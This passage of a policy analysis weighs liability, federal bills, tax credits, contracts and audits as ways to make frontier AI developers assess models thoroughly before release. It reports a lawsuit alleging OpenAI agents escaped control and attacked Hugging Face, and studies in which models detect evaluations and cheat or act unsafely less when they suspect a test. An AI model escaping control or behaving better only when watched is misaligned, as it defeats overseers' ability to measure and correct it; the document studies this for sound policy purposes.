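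The timing of reports would be easier to study. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card (similar to a system card but shorter) about three weeks later. California now requires large developers to publish their reports by the day of release. If late reports have declined more among the companies the law covers than among others, the law is probably part of the reason. Developers could still meet the deadline without testing their models more thoroughly.

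### Liability after the harm

A government can also make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much to test. Nobody then has to set a standard for assessment in advance. The developer compares the cost of testing with the damages it might avoid paying.

Suppose six more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1.5% to 1%. A developer that would have to pay for all the damage saves an expected $50 million, more than the $36 million shortfall, so it does the tests. If the victims have only a 50% chance of proving their case, the saving falls to $25 million and the developer stops early. If the company could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, the saving is $10 million even when the victims are sure to win. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, unless the law also requires insurance.

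Liability can also discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway has created evidence for anyone who later sues it. A duty to assess risks makes it harder for the company to stay ignorant, and liability gives it a reason to act on what it finds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations, but that lawmakers still have to turn the principle into a workable standard.

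California is trying to hold OpenAI responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. On 16 November the California Attorney General's Office filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the company and the OpenAI Foundation. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company days later. It also says that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping, and that the company has admitted losing control of them more than 80 times during testing.

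The first page of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The older laws suit this case in some ways. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, while SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident largely depends on death, injury or catastrophic damage. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards, a familiar kind of unfair competition claim.

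The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the state would need 14,400 violations to reach $36 million. The court has not yet decided the case, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than the money. OpenAI's spokesman told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

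The case concerns the safety of testing, and the harm came before any release. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards from models it experiments with. But testers often need a model without safeguards, so a law that requires thorough testing should also require developers to contain the model securely. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is more relevant to assessment before release. Barmann reports that it accuses the company of releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

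### Three bills before Congress

Congress has yet to pass a comparable federal law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the news site Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

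Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original version in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte led that version with Trahan but has not formally joined her on the revised bill.

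Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

The draft SAFE AI Act would go furthest in requiring thorough assessment. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grew, and require meaningful human oversight of their research.

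The bills differ on who does the testing, which matters because a bottleneck could lead the government to approve models without adequate testing or delay safe ones. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on another proposal for testing before release, warns that such a requirement would work only if the federal testing agency had enough staff and tools to keep up. It also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs.

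The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with support from both parties, but it has just one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Anthropic released three generations of its Fable and Mythos models between June and November 2026. At that pace, it would release about seven more before most of the measures took effect.

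### Small firms, immature methods and relocation

A small company may struggle to pay for an assessment designed for a large one. In the example, ten weeks of testing cost $25 million in staff, computing and outside testers. That is 0.25% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but half for one that earns $50 million. A strict law could therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

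California exempts companies below its revenue threshold from most of the law. If such a company trains a frontier model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not include a summary of catastrophic risks. The exemption keeps compliance costs low for small companies, but it also frees a start-up with an extremely capable model and few sales from the main duties. The Legislature recognised that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need another law.

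Critics also say that legislators are setting rules before researchers know how to test AI properly. Casper and colleagues quote several versions of this argument. Governor Newsom wanted rules based on empirical evidence when he vetoed California's 2024 bill. The investor Martin Casado wanted to wait until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The critics are right that tests go out of date. If a law had specified Anthropic's older automated tests two years ago, it might now require little more than paperwork.

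Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it, because companies hold much of the information and choose what to disclose. They want the first rules to help outsiders identify and study the risks. They note that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based policy had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article sceptically, though its argument could still be sound.

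Duties to document and disclose can still apply when testing methods change, but they leave developers free to choose weak tests. A regulator could require strong tests and update its standards as methods change, but any mistakes it made would bind every company. Under an incentive, a developer could try a different method and lose only the payment.

The last major objection is that developers may leave Europe. A developer could avoid the AI Act by keeping its model out of the EU, but moving its offices would achieve little, because the Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its dispute with European regulators was mainly about data protection. A developer that expected to earn $200 million in profit from European sales would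 probably accept a $36 million shortfall, while one that expected $20 million would stay away.

If a developer kept a model out of Europe to avoid a European law, Europeans would lose the product and still face some of the danger, since someone elsewhere could use the model to attack them. A federal American law would be harder to avoid because most frontier developers are based in the United States and earn much of their money there. But it would have less influence over a foreign developer that lets people download its models for free and has few American customers.

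## Is the money large enough to change what leading developers do?

A payment or a fine changes a developer's behaviour only if it exceeds the private shortfall, which was $36 million in the examples so far. The figure is probably higher for the largest developers, because they now earn so much each week that even a short delay is expensive.

### What the leading developers earn and spend

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and made an operating loss of $693 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion and the run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at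 $81 billion. Anthropic told investors that it made an adjusted profit that quarter, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026).

OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to press reports of its accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its run rate had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number*, a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI (You and Bye, 2026). Google can draw on its parent company, Alphabet, which took in more than $100 billion in one quarter of 2025.

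These companies have enough cash for testing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale.

Growth this fast reduces the influence of any sum fixed in dollars. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum equalled 17% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025, but only 1.2% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. A payment or fine set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the company, so a legislature would not have to keep raising it as it would a fixed dollar amount.

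### The cost of a four-week delay

Consider an imaginary developer with revenue of $78 billion a year, or $1.5 billion a week, slightly below Anthropic's run rate. It has a new model ready to sell, but a thorough assessment would take four more weeks. Assume that:

- 200 staff work on the assessment at a cost of $1 million a year each, or about $15 million for the four weeks;
- the tests use 1% of the developer's computing, which costs about $31 million if the developer spends as much as Anthropic did in the third quarter (nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*);
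- outside testers charge $4 million;
- the extra testing brings the developer $40 million in benefits of its own, such as fewer accidents;
- half of any revenue it loses would have been profit, a little more than the 45% Anthropic had left after paying for computing in the first half of 2026.

Staff, computing and outside testers cost $50 million in total. The old model stays on sale during the delay, so the developer loses only what the new one would have added:

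*L = w × R × g × h*

Here *w* is the number of weeks, *R* is weekly revenue, *g* is the proportion by which the new model would raise revenue, and *h* is the share of lost revenue that would have been profit. If the new model would raise revenue by 5%, the developer loses 4 × 1,500 × 0.05 × 0.5 = $150 million. It loses more if some customers switch to a rival during the delay and stay there.

| | Minor upgrade (adds 1% to revenue) | Major upgrade (adds 5%) | Major upgrade, and rivals take 1% of revenue for a year |
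|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, computing and outside testers | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Profit lost during the four weeks | $30m | $150m | $150m |
| Profit lost to rivals afterwards | $0 | $0 | $390m |
| Developer's own benefit from the testing | −$40m | −$40m | −$40m |
| **Private shortfall** | **$40m** | **$160m** | **$550m** |

Delay makes up 75% of the costs for the major upgrade, or 92% if customers leave. Delay costs more than the testing whenever the new model would add more than about 1.7% to revenue.

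The amount a new model adds is the hardest of these numbers to guess. Anthropic's run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, or about 7.6% a month, so 5% is plausible. But a company can also grow by selling its existing models to more customers. And some customers who have to wait for a new model will buy it later, and to that extent the example overstates the loss.

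Anthropic's position also suggests that delay matters more to it than the cost of testing. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company is willing to have outside evaluators on its premises but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A company would behave this way if it could easily afford evaluators but feared falling behind its rivals.

### Which payments and penalties would be enough

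The table below applies the main incentives and penalties to the same developer. It assumes that half the revenue from a government contract is profit, which is generous.

| Payment or penalty | Value to the developer | Shortfalls it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on the cost of the assessment | $12.5m | None |
| 25% credit on all safety research | $49m to $244m a year | $40m, and $160m if the safety budget is large |
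| Grant the size of OpenAI's in 2017 | $30m | None |
| Pentagon contract with a $200m ceiling | Up to $100m | $40m |
| Contract worth $1bn a year | Up to $500m a year | $40m and $160m |
| California's maximum fine | $1m per violation | None |
| New York's maximum fine | $3m per violation | None |
| European Union's maximum fine | $2.34bn | All three, if the chance of paying it is at least 24% |

The estimated value of the credit on all safety research is based on Anthropic's research and development budget, which is $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, according to a chart in R&D World. If the company spends at the same rate all year and devotes 1% to 5% of its budget to safety, a 25% credit is worth between $49 million and $244 million. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on safety, which suggests that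 safety's share is within or below the 1% to 5% range. The credit covers the $160 million shortfall only if safety receives at least 3.3% of the research budget and the developer loses the whole credit when it skips the assessment.

OpenAI made an operating loss of about $21 billion in 2025, so it might wait years to use a nonrefundable credit.

An annual payment also has to cover every release that year. Three major upgrades would bring a total shortfall of $480 million, almost the whole profit from the $1 billion contract. Contracts of that size exist for military software. In August 2025 the US Army announced an agreement to buy up to $10 billion of software and services over ten years from Palantir, which mostly builds on other companies' AI models. But the $10 billion is a maximum, and the Army could end up buying far less.

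Some federal agencies have paid almost nothing for AI. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their chatbots for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. An agency can't put much pressure on a developer by withholding such a small payment. But the companies presumably wanted future sales and many government users, so access to the government was worth more to them than these prices.

Losing that access can cost far more than losing a single contract. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company would not agree to all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also labelled the company a national security risk. Anthropic has said this label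 could put billions of dollars in revenue at risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Losing $2 billion in revenue would cost the developer in the example $1 billion in profit, more than any of the three shortfalls.

Yet Anthropic refused, and its sales kept growing. This is only one case, and the company objected to the condition on principle. It might accept a testing condition for much less money, since it already does a lot of testing. Still, the case shows that even very large sums do not guarantee that a developer will agree.

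The European fine is the only penalty in the table large enough to matter by itself, but the AI Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year, so the maximum lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. The maximum fine on OpenAI in 2026 would be about $392 million, 3% of its 2025 revenue. The expected fine would exceed a $160 million shortfall if the company thought it had at least a 41% chance of paying the maximum, but it would be less than a $550 million shortfall even if the fine were certain.

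If a law made every major developer wait the same four weeks, the $550 million shortfall would fall to $160 million or less, because no rival could take customers during the delay.

The buyers' credit is the only tax incentive that comes close to covering the largest shortfall. If American businesses bought $20 billion of the developer's services a year, a 10% credit would give them $2 billion, and the developer would have to raise its prices enough to capture 27.5% of that to make up the $550 million shortfall. The government would pay the full $2 billion every year for this one developer.

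Even a large payment could be good value for the public. Paying a developer $550 million to assess one model would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.055 percentage points. Damage on that scale may be more than any insurer could cover. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

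### What tax credits have done for research

Economists have good evidence that research tax credits lead companies to do more research. They usually express the effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when its after-tax cost falls by 1%.

Hall's study of American manufacturers in the 1980s found an elasticity of about one, enough for the credit to generate more research spending than it cost in lost tax. Nirupama Rao's *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* (2016) used confidential tax returns from the same decade and found a stronger response. When research became 10% cheaper, companies raised their research spending relative to sales by about 20% in the short run.

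*Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2016) provides particularly convincing evidence. In 2008 Britain doubled the size limit below which companies could claim its more generous research relief. The economists compared companies just below the new limit with similar companies just above it, and found that the elasticity of research spending with respect to its after-tax cost was about 2.6. They thought the effect was so large partly because the smaller companies in their study had trouble raising money. Frontier developers don't have that trouble, so their response would probably be weaker.

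A 25% credit on every dollar of safety research would raise a $195 million budget to $260 million at an elasticity of one, and would more than double it at an elasticity of 2.6. In the first case, the extra $65 million of research would cost the government $65 million. But under a credit that compares spending with the previous year's, the developer effectively saves only about 2.3 cents on each extra dollar, so the same budget would rise by between $5 million and $12 million.

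Two other studies suggest that the money may have less effect. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Daniel Wilson, 2009) found that research tax credits offered by American states increased research in those states but reduced it elsewhere by about as much. A credit for AI safety could similarly move the few qualified testers from one developer to another. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Austan Goolsbee, 1998) found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay, and that estimates ignoring this could overstate the effect of research policy by 30% to 50%.

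The evidence on the orphan drug credit is weaker because the Orphan Drug Act also gave companies seven years of market exclusivity. Wesley Yin's *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008) compared clinical trials before and after the Act for diseases that qualified and diseases that did not. The Act increased the annual number of new trials by about two-thirds for the more common rare diseases, but the increase did not last for the rarest ones. Yin concluded that a tax credit may not be enough where a drug would bring in little revenue. A 2015 report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young estimated that a third fewer orphan drugs would have been developed without the credit, but the biotechnology industry's trade association helped commission the report.

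Yin's result applies fairly well to AI assessment. A company runs more trials when a credit makes a promising market slightly more profitable, but the credit can't make up for a lack of revenue. A developer that assesses a model for longer may gain little revenue from it and lose a lot from the delay.

### Redirecting the next dollar

Arbel answers the objection that these sums are too small by arguing that a credit only has to redirect a developer's next dollar. This is true but incomplete. A developer compares the cost and benefit of doing a little more of something, so even a company with $131 billion in the bank can respond to a 25% discount. For research that doesn't delay a release, the discount applies to the full cost.

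An extra week of assessment before release also loses the developer profit, which the credit does not cover. For the major upgrade in the example, each week costs $12.5 million in staff, computing and outside testers and $37.5 million in lost profit. A 25% credit on the $12.5 million reduces the $50 million total by $3.1 million, or 6%. With an elasticity of one, the developer would add less than two days to a four-week assessment. For the minor upgrade, a week costs $20 million in total and the credit reduces that by 16%, so Arbel's argument is stronger for models that a developer is in no hurry to release.

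Scarce chips weaken the effect further. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that Anthropic's expansion suggests finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing. If the limit is how many chips and how much power a company can get, extra testing takes computing away from other uses. Suppose a company spends $10 million running chips for testing, and those chips could have earned $20 million serving customers. The credit would still be $2.5 million, or 12.5% of the earnings the company gives up.

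The saving also has to reach the people who make the decision. A tax credit normally goes to the company as a whole, and a research director who never sees the money has little reason to change plans. The company could solve this by adding the credit to the safety team's budget, and a law could require it to do so.

Arbel also proposes incentives based on prestige, including a presidential medal for AI safety. The precedent is the Baldrige Award, an American prize for quality management that carries no money. An official study estimated its benefits at roughly 820 times its cost, mostly because companies improved their processes while trying to win. A medal could matter to researchers who don't care about their company's tax bill, but it would not bring back customers lost while a release was delayed.

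### Who pays for safety in Tsoy's model

The example takes the developer's own benefit from testing as given. Tsoy models where that benefit comes from, in a market where one provider supplies competing clients such as travel agencies.

The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each client. The clients decide how much safety work to add themselves, then compete for customers. "Safety work" here means collecting data and training the model on it, so the results apply to risk assessment only by analogy.

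Each client adds safety work until more would cost as much as it saves in accidents. In Tsoy's model, a client aims for a total safety level of

*S = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))*

where *b* is the cost of the accidents that safety work could prevent, *A* is how strongly the client's profit depends on its costs, *λ* is the price of safety work, and *β* is how quickly accidents fall as safety work increases. Clients count the provider's work towards this level and add only what is missing. Because a safer model helps a client win business from its competitors, clients generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit.

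The provider can invest too little in safety. Suppose that $6 million of safety work would save each of ten clients $1 million, and that the provider can recover half of the savings through its fees. It would recover only $5 million, so it doesn't do the work, although the clients would save $10 million in total. They would be willing to share the cost, but each negotiates separately, so nobody arranges it. The provider invests more if clients pay a subscription than if they pay by the token, because it recovers more of the savings.

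Tsoy uses the model to compare three policies:

- **Audits.** A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from the provider or from its clients. This never reduces total safety work, but a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market or lead clients to stop using AI.
- **Fines.** A fine for accidents raises *b*, so clients want more safety, though everyone's profits fall. If *β* is 1, doubling *b* raises *S* by 41%.
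- **Subsidies.** A subsidy to clients lowers *λ* and raises profits as well as safety, but somebody has to pay for it. If *β* is 1, a 25% subsidy raises *S* by 15%.

Subsidising the provider may not increase total safety. If clients want a safety level of 100 and the provider supplies 60, they add 40. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 80, the clients add only 20 and the total is still 100. A subsidy increases the total only if the provider already does so much that clients add nothing. Requiring the provider to supply at least 80 would also leave the total at 100, but requiring 120 would raise it to 120.

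This is a problem for a tax credit for developers, at least where the danger is bad legal advice or offensive language. It probably doesn't apply to the gravest risks, which Tsoy leaves out. A travel agency has no reason to test whether the model behind its chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, so it would have no such safety work to cut back. But the agency also wouldn't pay the developer extra to run those tests.

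The model also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. In practice, a developer might save money by cheating, which would make audits and fines less effective than they are in the model.

### Small developers, universities and open-weight models

For a small developer, most of the shortfall is the assessment's direct cost. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 million a year, or about $1 million a week, and needs a simpler assessment that costs $2 million and takes four weeks. If its new model would add 5% to revenue, the delay costs it only about $100,000 in profit. A 25% credit would be worth $500,000, and a $30 million grant could pay for 15 such assessments. Delay might still be expensive for a start-up that needs to show investors a finished product before it runs out of money.

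Small companies also spend more on research when they can claim tax credits, especially refundable ones. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Ajay Agrawal, Carlos Rosell and Timothy Simcoe, 2020) examines a 2004 change that let more small Canadian companies claim a generous credit. Research spending rose by 17% at the companies that benefited, and by more at those that received cash because they owed no tax.

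American universities generally pay no income tax on their research, so an ordinary tax credit doesn't help them and grants are the better tool. A university lab loses no sales by delaying a release, though its researchers may worry that someone else will publish first.

Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to influence with money. A government can use such a model without buying anything from its developer, and a 10% credit on a free download is worth nothing. In Tsoy's theoretical model, a provider that collects no fees has no reason to invest in safety beyond the minimum, because clients can't pay it for a safer model. A grant would matter little to a large company that gives its model away and earns its money from advertising or cloud computing, but a non-profit lab might depend on one.

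A delay may cost an open-weight developer little in direct sales, so it could often afford to wait. Waiting is also more valuable to everyone else, because the developer can't recall or add safeguards to copies that people have downloaded.

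## Can the payer tell a thorough assessment from a thin one?

A payment large enough to cover a developer's shortfall is still wasted if the developer can collect it with a thin report. The payer can't directly observe how hard the developer looked for dangers. It sees invoices, dates, test scores and the report, all of which a developer can produce without looking very hard. A regulator deciding whether to fine a developer has the same problem.

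Suppose a payer accepts a thorough assessment with probability *t* and a thin one with probability *u*. A developer that cares only about money does the thorough work when

*(t − u)V ≥ D*

where *V* is the net value of the payment and *D* is the private shortfall, $36 million in the original example. A payer that always recognises both kinds needs to offer $36 million. If half of all thin reports get through, it needs to offer $72 million, and if it can't tell them apart, no sum is enough. The same condition holds for a fine, with *F* in place of *V*.

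### What each payer could check

The table compares what each payer, using its own staff and ordinary powers, could find out about the five marks of a thorough assessment.

| Mark | Tax office | Contracting officer | Foundation | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the serious risks | Only how the developer labels its spending | Whether the report covers each risk in the contract | The same, with advice from experts | Whether the report covers the required risks by current methods |
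| Tries hard to bring out abilities | Hours and computing, but not how well the testers used them | Very little | A good deal at a small lab, little at a large one | A good deal, if it can demand records and run its own tests |
| Has outsiders check the work | That the developer paid someone | Who they were and on what terms | Everything, if it hires them itself | Whether they meet its rules on independence |
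| Ends before release | Dates on invoices | The date the report arrives | The date the report arrives | The date the report arrives |
| Can change the release decision | Nothing | Only what the contract lets it see | What a board member or staff interviews reveal | Internal records of the decision |

Timing is the easiest mark of a thorough assessment to check, although a developer could test an early version of a model and release a later one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's conclusions can be right for the system examined but wrong for the company as a whole. A developer may run many versions at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and show the auditor only the one that behaves best. Adding a tool or relaxing a filter can also make recent results out of date.

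Effort is much harder to judge. A tester who spends a day on a model and one who spends six weeks may both report that they found no dangerous abilities. The tester who does less work is more likely to report this, so a payer that rewards reassuring results also rewards weak testing.

### What suppliers leave off their factsheets

Many American cities already ask AI suppliers to describe their products on a standard form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions, and more than 300 public bodies use it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed sheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from government.

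Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. When asked about performance, one supplier gave the time its product saved in writing reports. None of the reported evaluations used public data, so a buyer could not easily repeat them.

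The interviews help explain why. The coalition posts the sheets in a searchable registry, and suppliers treated them partly as advertising. Suppliers also worried that competitors would read any technical details. Some had built their product on another company's model and did not have the information. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete.

The sheets are voluntary, and the suppliers interviewed had at most 200 staff, so the study is weak evidence about frontier developers. Frontier developers also have trade secrets and lawyers, though. A government or foundation would probably get better answers if it asked the developer rather than the integrator for specific numbers and kept them confidential, but it would still have to take the developer's word for them. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining such forms with independent audits, trials or testing.

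### Research that existed only in the accounts

A tax office has a different weakness, because companies can relabel existing costs as whatever spending earns a tax break. The best evidence of this comes from China, which taxes approved high-tech companies at 15% instead of 25% if their research spending reaches a set share of sales, which is 3% for large companies. A large company with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million therefore saves 10 million yuan in tax by spending 30 million on research. If it has spent only 29 million, it can get the whole saving by relabelling 1 million of office costs as research.

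Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to look for companies relabelling other costs as research. Unusually many companies reported research spending just above the threshold. At the same point, their other administrative costs dropped sharply as a share of sales, as one would expect if they had relabelled some of those costs as research. The economists estimate that relabelling accounted for about 24% of reported research, so most of the research was real and the policy was still useful.

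Their simulations also suggest that a threshold works better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common. This supports paying AI developers only when they meet a standard in full, provided the standard depends on something harder to fake than spending.

British experience suggests that governments can badly underestimate the problem. The tax authority, HMRC, put error and fraud at less than 5% of research tax relief until it began checking a random sample of claims. It then estimated that they had cost £1.13 billion in 2020–21, or 16.7% of the relief. These figures include honest mistakes as well as relabelling.

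Relabelling could be even easier in AI, because much of the work makes models both safer and easier to sell. Training a model to follow instructions is one example. A developer could count the salaries of everyone on the team that does this training as safety spending without saying anything plainly false.

### Defence contractors that graded themselves

Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to meet a federal standard with 110 security requirements. At first it mostly relied on the contractors' own word. In 2019 its inspector general examined a small group of them and found that they did not consistently use basic protections such as multifactor login. From late 2020, contractors also had to submit a compliance score between −203 and 110.

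One of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the true score was −142. It did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, and it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 and Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle claims about their cybersecurity.

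All three cases began with whistleblowers, who used the False Claims Act. This law lets the American government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A whistleblower who brings a successful case usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money.

The Pentagon eventually decided to require outside certification. It began adding the new rules to contracts in November 2025 and planned to make outside assessments a common condition in November 2026, almost nine years after the original deadline. Annual self-assessment is still enough for the least sensitive work.

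MORSECORP's case also shows the value of a precise standard. Investigators could prove the score wrong because it depended on 110 specific requirements. Nobody could disprove a claim that a developer had tested its model "thoroughly", so an AI developer should attest to facts such as which version it tested, on what dates, for how many hours and with what results.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

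Rewarding results, such as high scores on safety tests, might avoid these accounting problems, but a developer could raise some of those scores just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of dozens of models, then compared it with the models' scores on safety tests. Scores on some tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge closely followed general ability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

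A payer could correct for ability by comparing each model with others of similar ability. If those models usually score 78 on a safety test and the new one scores 80, only two points count as progress on safety, even if the developer's previous model scored 65. But this requires many comparable models, and there are few at the frontier.

Test scores are also the wrong thing to reward if the aim is better risk assessment. An assessment is partly meant to find problems, and a developer that earns money from good scores has a reason to choose easy tests.

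### Models that recognise a test

Even a developer that works hard and reports honestly may get a misleading result if its model can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that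 Chinese models went from hardly ever recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

This matters if models behave differently in tests than elsewhere, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour and adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

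Other studies found different results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the true purpose of the test or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the researchers saw no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model suspected a test, noted that the correct answer might be to refuse, and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

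The error can be large. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of tasks when it suspects nothing and in 7% when it suspects a test, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. The tester will record a cheating rate of 9.7% (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34). Running the same tests for six more weeks won't bring that figure closer to 34%. The problem mainly affects tests of conduct, though it can also affect tests of ability if the model deliberately underperforms.

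More realistic tests can help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulations of ordinary use with real use, and found that the frequency of signs of test awareness differed by a factor of at most 2.6. In traditional alignment tests, such signs were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common as in real use. A payer could therefore require realistic simulations. It could also ask for an estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, which cheema found missing from Anthropic's report. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

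### Buying an audit at a stated level

A contracting officer who can't judge a test could require an audit by someone who can. A payer can use Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance to specify how much checking it wants. Their cost estimates, from January 2026, are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
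| 2. Moderate | Several months; partial access to model internals, decision records and staff | Careless work; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas they examine | Problems in other areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
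| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

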